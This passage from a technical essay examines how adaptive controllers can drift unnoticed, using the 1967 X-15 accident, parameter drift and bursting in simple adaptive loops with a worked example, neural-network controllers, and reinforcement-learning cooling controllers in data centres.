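The controller's fault record is more relevant to slow drift, because it shows how adaptation can hide evidence of faults. In 65 flights, two persistent failures affected the controller's performance. A pilot noticed one and reported that the aircraft was slightly out of trim. Eight other electronic components failed without affecting performance, and only maintenance technicians found these failures. NASA attributed this to backup channels, automatic monitors and the adaptive gain. Each axis had two channels,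 and if one failed, the gain changer in the other acted to supply the missing gain.

These figures don't show how much of the masking came from adaptation and how much from ordinary redundancy. The masking did its job, since the aircraft kept flying well and technicians later found the broken parts. But after such a failure the pilot had one channel instead of two and the aircraft felt the same, so its handling was poor evidence of how much protection was left.

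Pilots lost other cues too. The controller corrected automatically for changes in balance, so pilots no longer felt the nudge that confirmed the landing gear had lowered. As the aircraft slowed, its nose did not drop and the stick felt no different. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the aircraft felt completely solid until the pilot lost control. They attributed this to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, which a fixed-gain controller could do just as well, rather than to adaptation.

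Some pilots came to like the system, then had trouble with it and went back to distrusting it. Neil Armstrong ran into a problem on the system's fourth flight, in 1962. According to Lorenzo and colleagues, he tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode was holding it at a fixed angle to the airflow, and the aircraft strayed far from its planned course. The pilot and autopilot were in conflict, and the changing gain was again not responsible.

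Two other flights gave a clearer warning of what happened in 1967. The hydraulic actuators could turn the tail surfaces at no more than 26 degrees a second. When the controller commands faster movement, the surface moves at its top speed and falls behind, which engineers call rate saturation. A late correction can arrive when the aircraft is already swinging back, and so add to the swing. The result may be a limit cycle, an oscillation of roughly steady size. The late corrections sustain it, while the actuator's speed limit keeps it from growing.

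In both incidents, large, slow signals overloaded the electronics and masked the small, quick oscillation that should have made the gain changer cut the gain. The gain therefore rose above the critical value. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces to control roll and pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. Once the pitch commands had used all the surfaces' available movement, the pilot could not control roll. In one of the incidents, the pilot had triggered the problem with a fairly small movement of the stick. Both times, the pilot regained control after a short while.

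### The flight of 15 November 1967

The flight plan called for a climb to about 250,000 feet and a full list of experiments. One used a motor-driven probe in a pod on the right wingtip to measure the shock wave in front of it. The motor was a commercial product that had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so engineers assumed it would be safe at any altitude (NASA, 2015). They did not know that it contained a high-voltage component that would spark in thin air.

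*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timed sequence of what followed. Sixty seconds after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft's systems. Twenty-one seconds later, Adams reported that two malfunction lights had come on, one for the flight-data computer and one for the instruments. With the lights still on, he switched the displays to data from that computer and changed the main attitude indicator to a special mode for precise pointing. The indicator looked much the same in both modes, and nothing on it showed clearly which one was in use.

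The noise also reached the gain changer, which repeatedly lowered the gain. This would hardly have mattered at lower altitude, but the engineers had also used the gain as a sign of how thin the air was. To save fuel, the reaction controls switched on automatically when the average gain rose to 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent. This worked as long as a low gain meant thick air, but now electrical noise was lowering it. The reaction controls were therefore off for most of the time above the atmosphere, when Adams needed them most, and no cockpit light showed that they were off. By coincidence, they had just come back on each time the plan called for a particular manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when Adams was most likely to be testing it.

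Adams rocked the wings, as planned, to help the experiment, but tilted them further than intended, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Near the top of the climb Adams took the left-hand stick, which worked the reaction controls directly, probably because the aircraft was not responding properly. Pilots were supposed to disengage the MH-96 when using that stick, but Adams apparently forgot. The inputs that followed would have made sense with the attitude indicator in its normal mode, but it was in the special mode, and they turned the nose further from the direction of flight.

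Controllers on the ground saw their incoming data turn erratic when the arcing began, and one reported unusually large control movements and thought the pilot was having trouble. No one told Adams this. Instead, the flight controller told him that the heading was going in the right direction, "real good", and 24 seconds later that the aircraft was a little high but in good shape.

Adams then reported that the controls seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later he said, "I'm in a spin". *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. By then the aircraft had turned sideways to its flight path. Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, the ground told him to retract the experiment and switch on the camera.

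The aircraft made three turns and came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Adams's efforts and the aircraft's natural stability had both helped. A skilled pilot might have had a chance from there. But during the spin, the violent motion and large commands had masked the small oscillation that the gain changer was designed to detect, as on the two earlier flights, and all the gains had gone to their maximum. The air was thickening fast, so the critical gain was falling.

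Seven seconds after the recovery, the pitch loop entered a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed, about once every second and a half, and Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. The oscillation also kept the gain changer from lowering the gain as it normally would have. Seventeen seconds later the loads exceeded what the structure could bear, and the X-15 broke up around 60,000 feet, less than five minutes after its release.

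### Did adaptation cause the accident?

The original accident board focused largely on the pilot and the control room. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended a heading display for ground controllers and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues treat the idea that Adams was disoriented as speculation, and find no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the planned manoeuvres.

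Engineers have disagreed more about the controller. For the 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 on a typical high-altitude mission. Eighty seconds in, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80 per cent to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its course near the top of the climb and fell into a spin, with the adaptive gains in a limit cycle.

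They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the failure. The aircraft completed its mission almost as well as it had with no failure. The new controller measured more of the aircraft's motion and adjusted many parameters instead of one gain per axis. It also calculated how much of the error arose because a control surface had reached its maximum angle, and ignored that part when adapting. Otherwise it would have kept increasing its commands to a surface that could turn no further. They concluded in the 2008 paper that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) developed the argument further.

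That goes well beyond what their simulation can support. Nothing in Thompson and Welsh's account suggests that a tail surface lost most of its effect. The noise did its damage by lowering the gain and switching off the reaction controls. The model replaces Adams with an automatic loop that steers back toward the planned altitude and speed and can't misread an instrument. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did. The redesigned controller allows for limits on how far a surface can turn, but the real tail had reached its limit on how fast it could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later presented an adaptive controller with guaranteed stability under hard limits on both. So the simulation is decent evidence that a modern design can survive a sudden loss of control effectiveness, but weak evidence about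 what would have saved Adams.

Jeb Orr, a control engineer, reached a very different conclusion in the *Journal of Aircraft* in 2017. Orr reproduced the limit cycle seen in the flight data, concluded that the dynamics of adaptation were not a causal factor, and blamed a latent error in the design of a filter. Filters can cause limit cycles because they delay signals, and delay lowers the critical gain. NASA's engineers had run into a similar problem before the MH-96 first flew. They added a filter to keep the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency of vibration, and the extra delay produced limit cycles. They had to compromise by lowering the whole range of gains.

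The other X-15s provide some support for Orr's argument. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reports limit cycles, mainly in roll, on early flights with the non-adaptive system when its gain and the air pressure on the aircraft were both high. This kind of oscillation can evidently occur without an adaptive controller if the gain is too high for the amount of delay.

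NASA's 2014 review is closer to Orr's position than it first seems. In their slides on the accident, Barshi and colleagues list the design of the adaptive gain among the contributing factors, because it allowed a failure in the controller to interfere with the pilot's control. They also list the MH-96's known tendency to enter limit cycles near maximum gain. But the adaptive gain is not on their separate list of causal factors, which contains the failure to test the experiment's equipment and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn the pilot. The two positions are not independent, since Orr co-wrote the slides and was technical lead of the review, according to the notice for Orr's lecture *NASA’s First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*.

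The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Orr's filter and the slow actuators may fully explain why the tail oscillated at that gain. But the gain was so high as the aircraft fell into thick air partly because the gain changer had driven it to the maximum during the spin and then failed to bring it down. Adaptation had also done harm earlier in the flight, when the noise lowered the gain and the reaction controls went off. Thompson and Welsh thought the adaptive concept was not solely to blame but "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical complications. That still seems the fairest verdict. The fixed-gain X-15s used much less gain, so they would have been less likely to enter the final limit cycle, though Adams might have entered the spin in one of them too.

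The failure fits the pattern Perrow described, in which parts of a system interact in ways nobody planned. A wingtip experiment disturbed a gain, which switched off a set of rockets. People's practices had also drifted slowly. The 2015 NASA article quotes Orr on the complacency that grew as the X-15 came to seem like a routine aircraft. Engineers added equipment without fully checking how it would interact with the electronics, and switch positions changed until all three aircraft had different instrument panels, though this caused no problems on nearly every flight.

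NASA later used adaptive control in its Space Launch System, a rocket for carrying crews beyond Earth orbit, but gave it a smaller role. A conventional fixed-gain controller flies the rocket. The adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. Its designers tied it directly to conventional stability margins. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 fighter made to respond like the rocket, flying more than 100 simulated launch trajectories, including extreme cases.

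## Parameter drift and bursting in a simple adaptive loop

The MH-96 started afresh on every flight, so its gain had only minutes to change. An industrial controller may run for months without a break, and its settings can move far before anyone notices. Control engineers call this movement parameter drift when ordinary operation neither reveals nor corrects it, and it sometimes ends in bursting. It is a very pure form of machine-driven drift, and a few lines of algebra show how it works.

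### Excitation

Parameter drift begins when measurements contain too little information to determine the parameters. For example, a thermostat might estimate two numbers: how strongly the heater warms a room and how quickly the room loses heat. While the heater setting and the temperature stay constant, the readings show only that heating and heat loss balance, so a powerful heater in a draughty room fits them as well as a weak heater in a well-insulated one. Telling the two apart requires changing the setting and measuring how fast the temperature responds.

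Engineers call a signal persistently exciting if it keeps supplying this kind of information. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give the standard definition. Let φ be the list of measured signals that the controller uses for estimation, with one entry for each parameter. Then φ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T, k₁ and k₂ such that, for every starting time t,

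k₁I ≤ ∫ φφᵀ dτ ≤ k₂I, integrating from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. The left-hand inequality means that every combination of parameters must leave at least a minimum trace, k₁, in the data during every window of length T. The right-hand one only rules out infinite signals. Because the condition has to hold for every window, a lively start-up followed by months of steady running does not meet it.

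A constant signal can identify one parameter. By the usual rule, given by Hovd and Bitmead in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, each sine wave of a different frequency can identify two more. An engineer can choose rich enough signals in a laboratory, but Tsakalis (1997) points out in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that the designer has little or no say over the signals in a working control loop. Good control makes the problem worse, because holding the system steady also removes the variation the controller needs to identify its parameters.

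In Hovd and Bitmead's account, the estimates soon reach values that explain the data well, but if the signals do not excite the plant enough, many other values explain the data equally well. With two parameters, these values often form a line. Measurement noise moves the estimates along the line, and nothing pulls them back because every point on it fits equally well. This does no harm until the estimates approach values at which the plant would hardly respond to its input. The controller then makes violent moves to compensate for a weak response that the plant does not actually have, and the output swings widely. These swings provide a lot of information about the plant, so the estimates quickly return to sensible values. Once the loop settles, the signals again carry too little information, and the drift resumes.

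España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analyzed this cycle mathematically for a very simple plant. The swing and the recovery are short, while the drift between them can be extremely slow. An operator might therefore see a long record of excellent control with a few unexplained upsets. They also found conditions under which the drift never reaches the unstable region and the loop settles permanently on its target.

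### A worked loop

One of Hovd and Bitmead's simulations uses a plant with only two parameters, a and b:

next output = −a × present output + b × input

The true values of a and b are both 0.7. If the input stays constant, the output settles at b/(1 + a), or 0.412, times the input. A constant input therefore determines only this ratio, and any estimates â and b̂ that satisfy b̂ = 0.412 × (1 + â) fit the steady data perfectly. In the simulation, the estimates started far from this line, at â = 2 and b̂ = 6, quickly reached it, and then drifted along it.

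Nothing in that simulation acts on the estimates, so the drift cannot cause any trouble. The following controller is an addition for illustration:

u = (r + ây)/b̂

Here u is the input, y the present output and r the target. The formula gives the input that would put the next output exactly on target if the estimates were right. For estimates on the line, 0.7/b̂ equals 1.7/(1 + â), and substituting this into the plant's equation gives

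next deviation = (−0.7 + 1.7â/(1 + â)) × present deviation

where the deviation is the output minus the target. The number in brackets decides whether a disturbance dies out.

| Estimate â | Matching b̂ | Multiplier | Effect on a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (true value) | 0.70 | 0 | Gone after one step |
| 0 | 0.41 | −0.7 | Changes sign and shrinks by 30 per cent each step |
| −0.1 | 0.37 | −0.89 | Changes sign and shrinks by 11 per cent each step |
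| −0.15 | 0.35 | −1 | Swings from side to side without shrinking |
| −0.5 | 0.21 | −2.4 | Changes sign and more than doubles each step |

Steady tracking is exact in every row. When the output is on target and nothing disturbs it, the controller applies the same input whatever the value of â, and its model correctly predicts that the output will stay where it is. The prediction error is zero, so the update rule leaves â unchanged. An engineer watching the output, the input and the prediction error could not distinguish a loop that removes disturbances in one step from an unstable one. No instrument on the plant measures the safety margin, which is the distance between â and the safety boundary at â = −0.15.

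The multiplier also measures how strongly a disturbance at one moment carries over to the next, which is close to what Perrow meant by coupling. It goes from 0 to −2.4 even though the plant, the target and the control law have not changed.

At â = −0.5, a deviation of 0.01 would grow to about 63 in ten steps if the estimates stayed fixed. But large swings correct the estimates. Suppose the target is 1 and a disturbance raises the output to 2. Hovd and Bitmead's basic update rule adds φ × error ÷ (c + φᵀφ) to the estimates at each step, where φ is the pair (u, −y) and c is a constant. With c set to 1 and no noise, the output goes from 2 to −1.4, then 2.19, 1.79 and 1.01. After three updates, both estimates are about 0.68, very close to their true values. With the output steady again, the drift can resume.

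Small deviations correct the estimates much less than large ones do, because the movement along the line depends on the error multiplied by a part of the signal, and both are proportional to the deviation. A deviation one tenth as large therefore produces a hundredth of the correction, which noise can easily exceed.

The example makes drift look more dangerous than it often is. Noise could equally carry â upwards, where the loop stays stable but corrects disturbances more slowly. A real loop would also often correct itself soon after crossing −0.15, before the swings became violent.

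Hovd and Bitmead's other simulation does include an adaptive controller, and its parameter estimates drifted slowly. The plant had five unknown parameters, and the target was the sum of two sine waves, which is enough to identify only four of them. Over more than 1.8 million samples, the estimates drifted by less than about 2 per cent. Tracking was as good as in a comparison run without drift, so nobody could have detected the drift from the controller's performance.

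A wrong estimate does no harm until a disturbance or a change of target makes it matter, as with the dropped procedures in Snook's applied state.

### Why small disturbances matter

The early stability proofs for adaptive controllers assumed that the designer knew roughly how complex the plant was and that no outside disturbance reached it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) dropped both assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They gave a standard controller a mostly simple plant with some fast dynamics that the controller's model left out.

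In one simulation, the target was a constant 2, and a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.5 disturbed the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. In another simulation, the target was zero and the disturbance was constant. The output stayed slightly off zero for a long time while the gain drifted, and then the loop became unstable again.

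This happens because the disturbance puts the same sine wave into both the error and the signal that the update rule multiplies it by. When the two waves are in step, their product is never negative, so every cycle pushes the gain in the same direction. This drift is closer to Rasmussen's migration than the wandering in Hovd and Bitmead's example is, because it combines a gradient with random variation.

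A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance keeps the loop stable about four times as long. They also found that the loop could become unstable without any disturbance. When the target varied at 16.1 radians a second, the neglected dynamics reversed the plant's response, so the correction reinforced the error.

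Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods, but this was too sweeping. In their runs with a constant target, the controller adjusted two parameters, but a constant target provides only enough information to identify one, so the other was free to drift. A target that varies strongly enough, at frequencies where the model is accurate, makes it possible to identify both. Still, the conditions they chose were realistic, since many real processes have constant targets and persistent small disturbances.

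The loops in those simulations went unstable and stayed that way. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, studied loops that recover. España and Praly credit Anderson with first showing that disturbances can cause abrupt, explosive but bounded errors, and with tracing them to a target that is not persistently exciting. They add that bursts can still occur with a persistently exciting target if its variation is weak compared with the disturbance.

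Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives an example with one parameter and no noise. The true parameter is 1.5 and the target is 1, but the plant is subject to a constant offset of 0.9 that the controller's model omits. The loop can settle with the output on target and the estimate at 2.4, because the error in the parameter compensates for the missing offset. In general, the parameter error at this equilibrium equals the offset divided by the target. If adaptation is slow, the equilibrium is stable only while the offset is smaller than the target. With a larger offset, the output repeatedly leaves the target, bursts and returns. A plant with a target near zero is therefore especially vulnerable, since even a small offset produces a large parameter error.

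Tsakalis found that the maximum size of a burst depends on the range of parameter values the algorithm allows and on the size of the plant's signals, but hardly at all on the size of the disturbance.

The proof starts with any wrong set of parameters and constructs a case in which the algorithm learns them. If the signals are weak enough, a tiny disturbance can make the data exactly match what the wrong parameters would produce if they were true. An algorithm that learns correctly from clean data will therefore settle on the wrong values. If the signals then suddenly grow in the direction where the wrong parameters matter most, the error jumps. A smaller disturbance requires weaker signals and may need a longer quiet period, but the burst can be just as large.

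The plant can also change while the estimates stay still. If equipment ages during a quiet period, the true parameters may change without showing in the data, and the error appears when the signals pick up again. The controller's margin shrinks even though the controller itself has not changed.

These results are worst cases. Tsakalis chose disturbances that perfectly mimic a wrong plant, which ordinary noise is unlikely to do for long. The results therefore give little indication of how often bursts happen, but they show that a large burst is possible even when disturbances are small.

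### Remedies and their costs

A dead zone stops the updates whenever the prediction error is below a threshold. If the threshold is larger than any error noise can produce, noise can no longer move the estimates. This makes the controller less accurate, because it also ignores small errors that come from a wrong model. Tsakalis simulated a loop that alternated between 85 time units of weak signals and 15 units with a target of 1. A dead zone greatly reduced the bursts, but the peak error during the active periods was nearly twice the target. The designer also needs to know in advance how large the disturbances will be. If the plant changes slowly, a dead zone no longer guarantees a small peak error.

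Leakage adds a term to the update rule that pulls the estimates toward reference values chosen by the designer. Strong leakage can prevent bursts, but it also biases the estimates when the data are informative. Hovd and Bitmead remark that a designer would need considerable luck to choose reference values that describe the plant accurately. Weak leakage causes less bias but may not prevent bursts. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which bursts occurred with and without a common form of leakage.

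Hovd and Bitmead's own proposal, directional leakage, applies the pull only to combinations of parameters that the data do not determine. In the two-parameter example, it would act along the line but not across it. In their simulations, the estimates stopped drifting, with no loss of accuracy in the steady output. But the estimates settled at a point on the line that depended on the reference values, and that point need not be the true one. If a designer chose reference values near â = −0.5, the leakage would pull the illustrative loop toward instability.

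Projection keeps the estimates within a preset range. For the illustrative loop, keeping â at or above zero would be enough, since the multiplier then stays between −0.7 and 1. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth version of projection to prove robustness to neglected dynamics for linear plants with constant parameters and measurable internal states.

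The range is difficult to choose because the controller cannot follow a changed plant if the range is too narrow, but a range that is too wide may contain unstable values. In Tsakalis's simulation, the correct controller settings were 1 and −1. The permitted range also included 1 and 4, which made the loop unstable, and the estimates drifted close to those values during each quiet period. The bursts recurred until the simulation ended.

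Tsakalis therefore tested a parameter range that shrinks as data rule out values that no permitted disturbance could reconcile with the measurements. The first burst was about as bad as before, but the data from it kept later bursts small. Without the disturbance, the error still went to zero. This seems the best of the options Tsakalis compared, but it needs a reliable limit on the disturbance at every moment, takes more computation, and does not protect a plant that changes over time.

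Added test signals give the estimator the information it lacks. An operator could raise the target of the illustrative loop by 10 per cent and watch the response. With â at its true value, the output would reach the new target in one step. With â at −0.1, the output would overshoot the target and oscillate around it, and the oscillation would take about six steps to halve. The test would update the estimates and, in the second case, show the operator that the margin was small.

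A test signal disturbs the process and may spoil some of the product, use energy or wear out valves. It also has to be strong enough to stand out from the other disturbances. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) shows that variation in the target does not ensure equally strong variation in the signals inside the loop, which also depend on the loop's initial state. Some loops that start far from the right values converge extremely slowly, and engineers cannot assume that such loops will withstand disturbances.

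Engineers can also monitor excitation and pause the updates when it is too low. The method of Cao and colleagues determines which combinations of parameters the current data can identify, and updates only those. It can also let several estimators share information, so that a sensor with poor data on one combination can use information from a neighbour. An operator who could see which combinations were identifiable would at least know which estimates the current data did not support.

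### Is the problem under control?

Many control theorists would say that parameter drift is well understood and has well-known remedies. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) lists bursting and the Rohrs et al. counterexample among several past failures that theory can explain, and offers ways to avoid them. Tsakalis cites a series of results from after 1983 showing that modified algorithms keep every signal bounded even without excitation.

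Their case is strong, particularly for controllers with a few physically meaningful parameters. An engineer who knows that a valve's effect must lie between two values can enforce those limits and rule out much of the danger. Engineers can also learn from the theory what to look for, which is more than safety scientists can usually offer an organisation that may be drifting.

However, according to Tsakalis, the guarantees typically limit the average size of the error, not its peak. An error of 10 in one sample out of 10,000, with perfect tracking otherwise, gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. Yet one large error may be enough to cross a safety boundary. In 1997, Tsakalis still considered bursting a major obstacle to reliable adaptive control.

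Åström's analysis of noise gives another reason not to rely on averages. When sensor noise reaches the estimates, the loop behaves like a system whose coefficients vary at random. In the simplest such model, very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and if the noise is strong enough, their variance is infinite. A long quiet record can then be a very poor guide to the size of the next upset.

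Most of the remedies also depend on figures that a person has to know, such as the largest likely disturbance or the range of possible parameters, and these can go out of date. If a plant gets a noisier sensor and nobody widens the dead zone, the protection weakens even though the controller's code is unchanged.

### Neural networks and forgetting

A controller may use a neural network to represent the part of a plant that engineers could not model. The network has many more parameters than the loop in the example, and its weights usually have no physical meaning. Steady data therefore leave many more combinations of weights undetermined, and engineers know less about which values to forbid.

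The standard stability proof shows how the weights can drift. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, combine the tracking error s and the error in the weights into a single quantity V. In the simplest case, its rate of change is

dV/dt = −k₁s² + sε

where k₁ is the control gain and ε is the part of the plant's behaviour that the network cannot reproduce. V must fall when the tracking error is larger than ε/k₁, which stops that error from growing without limit. But the error in the weights does not appear on the right-hand side. When tracking is better than ε/k₁, V may rise, and since the tracking error is small, the growth can be in the weights. The proof promises good tracking without promising a good model, as in the two-parameter loop.

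In one simulation, a small quadrotor followed its planned path while some weights settled and others kept oscillating. This oscillation is not drift, and no burst occurred.

NASA and Boeing tested neural networks that learned in flight on a modified F-15B. In flights from 2003, a network updated its estimates of the aircraft's dynamics, but the flight controls did not make full use of them. In tests between 2006 and 2008, a network that kept learning affected control. According to Emami and colleagues, it improved pitch control when the engineers simulated structural damage. With faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations, to which the pilot's corrections contributed. The engineers changed the network's inputs because some were too closely correlated, made the weights decay during updates, and added dead zones. The last two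 are versions of the older remedies, and performance was much better by the end of the programme. These tests are good evidence that the remedies carry over to networks, but they covered only individual flights and so provide little evidence about drift over months.

*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) combines projection with concurrent learning, a method that stores past data and keeps learning from them when new data are uninformative. It proves that the error in the network's weights stays bounded and shrinks toward a limited residual. The proof requires a condition that is harder to meet the further the initial weights are from the correct ones.

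A larger network is not necessarily safer. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that extra layers or neurons may fit the plant better but can also make the network's output more sensitive to changes in its inputs and weights. This added sensitivity reduces how much unmodelled behaviour the loop can provably tolerate. How quickly that tolerance shrinks as the network grows is an open question.

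Estimation algorithms often multiply the weight of old data by a forgetting factor slightly below 1 at every step. Hovd and Bitmead explain that with a factor of exactly 1, the algorithm gradually stops adapting and can no longer follow a changing plant. Their longer simulation used 0.998, which gives a memory of about 500 samples. But old information fades even when no new information replaces it. In a direction without excitation, the algorithm's sensitivity to new data grows by a factor of 1/0.998 at each step, or about 22,000-fold over 5,000 steps, unless the designer caps it, as Hovd and Bitmead did. Without a cap, the first new measurement in that direction could change the estimates greatly.

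Neural networks can forget without any such factor. The same weights often serve many operating conditions, so learning from one condition may worsen the network's predictions for another, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network that learned throughout a mild summer could become less accurate for winter conditions and still perform well until the weather changed. Stored data help here too, although old records may be inaccurate if the plant has changed since. Some of the networks Emami and colleagues use have neurons that respond mainly to a limited range of inputs, which should also reduce forgetting.

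Reinforcement-learning controllers could burst in the same way, though the argument for this relies more on the shared mechanism than on recorded failures. Many of these controllers use one network to choose actions and another to estimate their long-run cost, and both learn from data that the controller's own actions produce. During training, the controller usually tries random actions, which work as test signals. Engineers have good reason to reduce this exploration once the controller is running real equipment, because random actions can be costly or dangerous. Freezing the weights as well prevents them from drifting, but it also prevents the controller from adapting to a changing plant. If learning continues with little exploration, the data may become as uninformative as the constant input in Hovd and Bitmead's example.

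## Data centre cooling: learned controllers and constraint limits

Data centres are among the few places where learning controllers have run real industrial equipment for months. Cooling typically takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Letting the servers run warmer can reduce that energy use, but servers that get too hot can fail. A safety margin therefore costs money, and the controller's objective includes the pressure that Rasmussen called a cost gradient.

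### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested a system that advised data centre operators on cooling settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how engineers trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use and pump speeds. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the advice would not break an operating limit. The engineers switched the recommendations on and off in a live data centre. With the recommendations on, cooling used 40 per cent less energy and the site's overall energy overhead fell by 15 per cent.

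Operators still had to check and carry out each of the AI system's recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found this too much work and asked for automation. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it predicted the effects of many possible actions, discarded those that looked unsafe or too uncertain, and sent the most efficient of the rest to the site. A local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before acting on them. If the AI system broke a safety constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the old rule-based controls at any time.

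Over nine months, the saving in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent, relative to the site's performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao credit the growing supply of training data. But a controller would also use less energy if it ran closer to its limits, and they do not report how close the temperatures came. They had deliberately confined the system to a narrow operating range, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. If they widened it mainly because the system had run for a long time without trouble, this would be much like the outward creep of Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary.

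### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar controller, BCOOLER, in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, for the chiller plant, which makes cold water for the air conditioning.

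BCOOLER could always satisfy the 59 constraints on its settings by never sending a forbidden one. Another 24 constraints applied to later sensor readings, for example that the water should stay at or below 45°F, so BCOOLER used ten neural networks to predict each reading. It added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average and rejected the setting if the total was over the limit. With a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.5°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 but fails if it is 1. Among the settings that passed, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of its decisions, it tried promising settings whose effects were less certain.

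The networks retrained every day. At first they learned little about the effects of the settings, because the old rule-based program had made the same choices over and over, and the networks could predict its results well from the weather and other conditions alone. This is the same lack of excitation that causes problems in adaptive loops. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem partly by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old program. The drawback is that the controller's past choices determine what its next version can learn.

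For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the old program controlled the plant on alternate days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the savings as 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the other site. The comparison is better than Google's because the two controllers faced similar weather and engineers had tuned the old program before the trial. BCOOLER broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old program. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or found no permitted setting, the old program took over until a person switched BCOOLER back on.

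### Later deployments

Other companies have mostly trained their controllers away from the plant. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in a physics simulator. In a pilot that began in 2021, the controller set the airflow in one data centre region. Temperatures stayed within specification, and by 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

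Zhan and colleagues trained a controller on past records from a commercial data centre in China, without a simulator. The operator let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all of them. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, it never broke a safety limit. It also kept the air supplied to the servers slightly cooler than the standard controllers had, by running the fans more slowly and opening the cold-water valves further. A controller therefore doesn't have to use up the safety margin to save energy, although the saving measured here covers only the cooling units in the room, not any extra energy used to chill the water.

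| System | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Recommendations switched off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | Performance before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling |
| BCOOLER, 2022 | Retuned rule-based program on alternate days | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
| Meta, 2024 | Earlier airflow control | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water |
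| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Standard controllers at similar server loads | 14–21% of room cooling energy relative to server energy |

These percentages cannot be ranked against each other because the baselines and equipment differ. The wider evidence is also thin. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 control studies from their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five involved physical hardware or a production site.

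Operators remain cautious about AI control. In Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues' *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 31 per cent said they would let a suitably trained AI system adjust equipment settings, such as cooling setpoints, within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025. Companies with experience of specialised AI tools rarely publish their results because they fear helping competitors. New companies are still entering the field. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint trial of a system that would predict the servers' thermal state and adjust the cooling to match.

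### Why the cheapest setting is often at a limit

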